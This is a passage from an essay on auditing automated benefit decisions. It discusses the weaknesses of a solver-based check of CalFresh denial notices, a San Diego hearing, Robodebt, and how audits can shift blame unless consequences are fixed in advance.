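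The check also seems too weak. The solver looks only for a contradiction, and the income rule doesn't define who is eligible. With only that rule, a county could refuse somebody who earned $1,000 a month "because you own a cat", and the solver would find no contradiction. A better check would test whether the refusal follows from the law and the facts, using the solver as in the refund example. If it didn't, the county would need another reason.

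A correct decision depends on the facts as well as the formula. In the San Diego hearing, the county used an income limit of $1,354, while the researchers used the higher limit of $2,082 that applies to some households. The man's income exceeded both, but the choice of limit would decide the case for someone who earned $1,800. He also testified that his unemployment benefits might end that month, and another regulation requires counties to count only income that they can reasonably expect. Checking only the rule cited in the notice would not address whether those benefits should count.

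A checker with the same gap would have approved Robodebt's debts. If it accepted $1,000 as the worker's income in each fortnight, the debt would follow from the benefit formula. To catch the error, the checker's formulas would need to record a separate income for every fortnight and treat a missing figure as unknown.

The tool could still help people find which regulation to look at, especially overworked legal aid lawyers. A person needs to review its results, because the F1 scores show that it often returns wrong rules along with the right one or misses some. Different sets of rules can also explain the same contradiction, so the rules it returns aren't necessarily the ones the county broke.

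### Whether audits only move the blame

One objection to all these tools is that an audit can do more to protect the organization than the people it harmed. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla say that a failed check shows that the justification is bad but doesn't show that the decision is wrong. An agency whose notices fail the CalFresh check could therefore rewrite them and still refuse the same people. If the notices pass, the agency could cite the result against anyone who complains, even if the checker only compared the notice with one formula.

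Detailed records can also shift blame to the person with the least power. Omar's record names caseworker 17. The city could discipline that caseworker, announce that it had fixed the problem, and never ask who had told caseworkers to treat back pay that way. It could also blame the company that supplied the model, which could reply that its model had read the payslips correctly. Omar could get a full explanation of the error and still be behind on his rent.

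Even penalties may not help the person affected. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets its AI Office fine companies over certain AI systems, but the fines go into the EU budget.

This objection is right about audits that have no consequences, but that doesn't mean people would be better off without them. The participants in Idaho could show that the formula was arbitrary only after experts had examined it, and Michigan's review identified thousands of people whom the agency had wrongly accused. Without such evidence, a court may have to choose between an applicant's word and an agency's.

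The better reply is to decide before an audit what will follow from it. The city could commit to answering for the whole decision, whoever made the mistake. It could also commit, if the auditor finds an error, to correcting Omar's claim within a fixed time and then searching for other claims with the same error, without waiting for those tenants to complain. A law or an independent tribunal would have to enforce these commitments, because the city could otherwise drop them.

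People also need protection while they wait for a decision. The man in San Diego received his notice on June 30, 2020 and asked for a hearing on July 6, before his benefits were due to stop on July 31. Because he had asked in time, the county kept paying him until the decision. He had acknowledged that he might have to repay the money, and he lost. But if the county had been wrong, he wouldn't have had to go without food assistance while he proved it.
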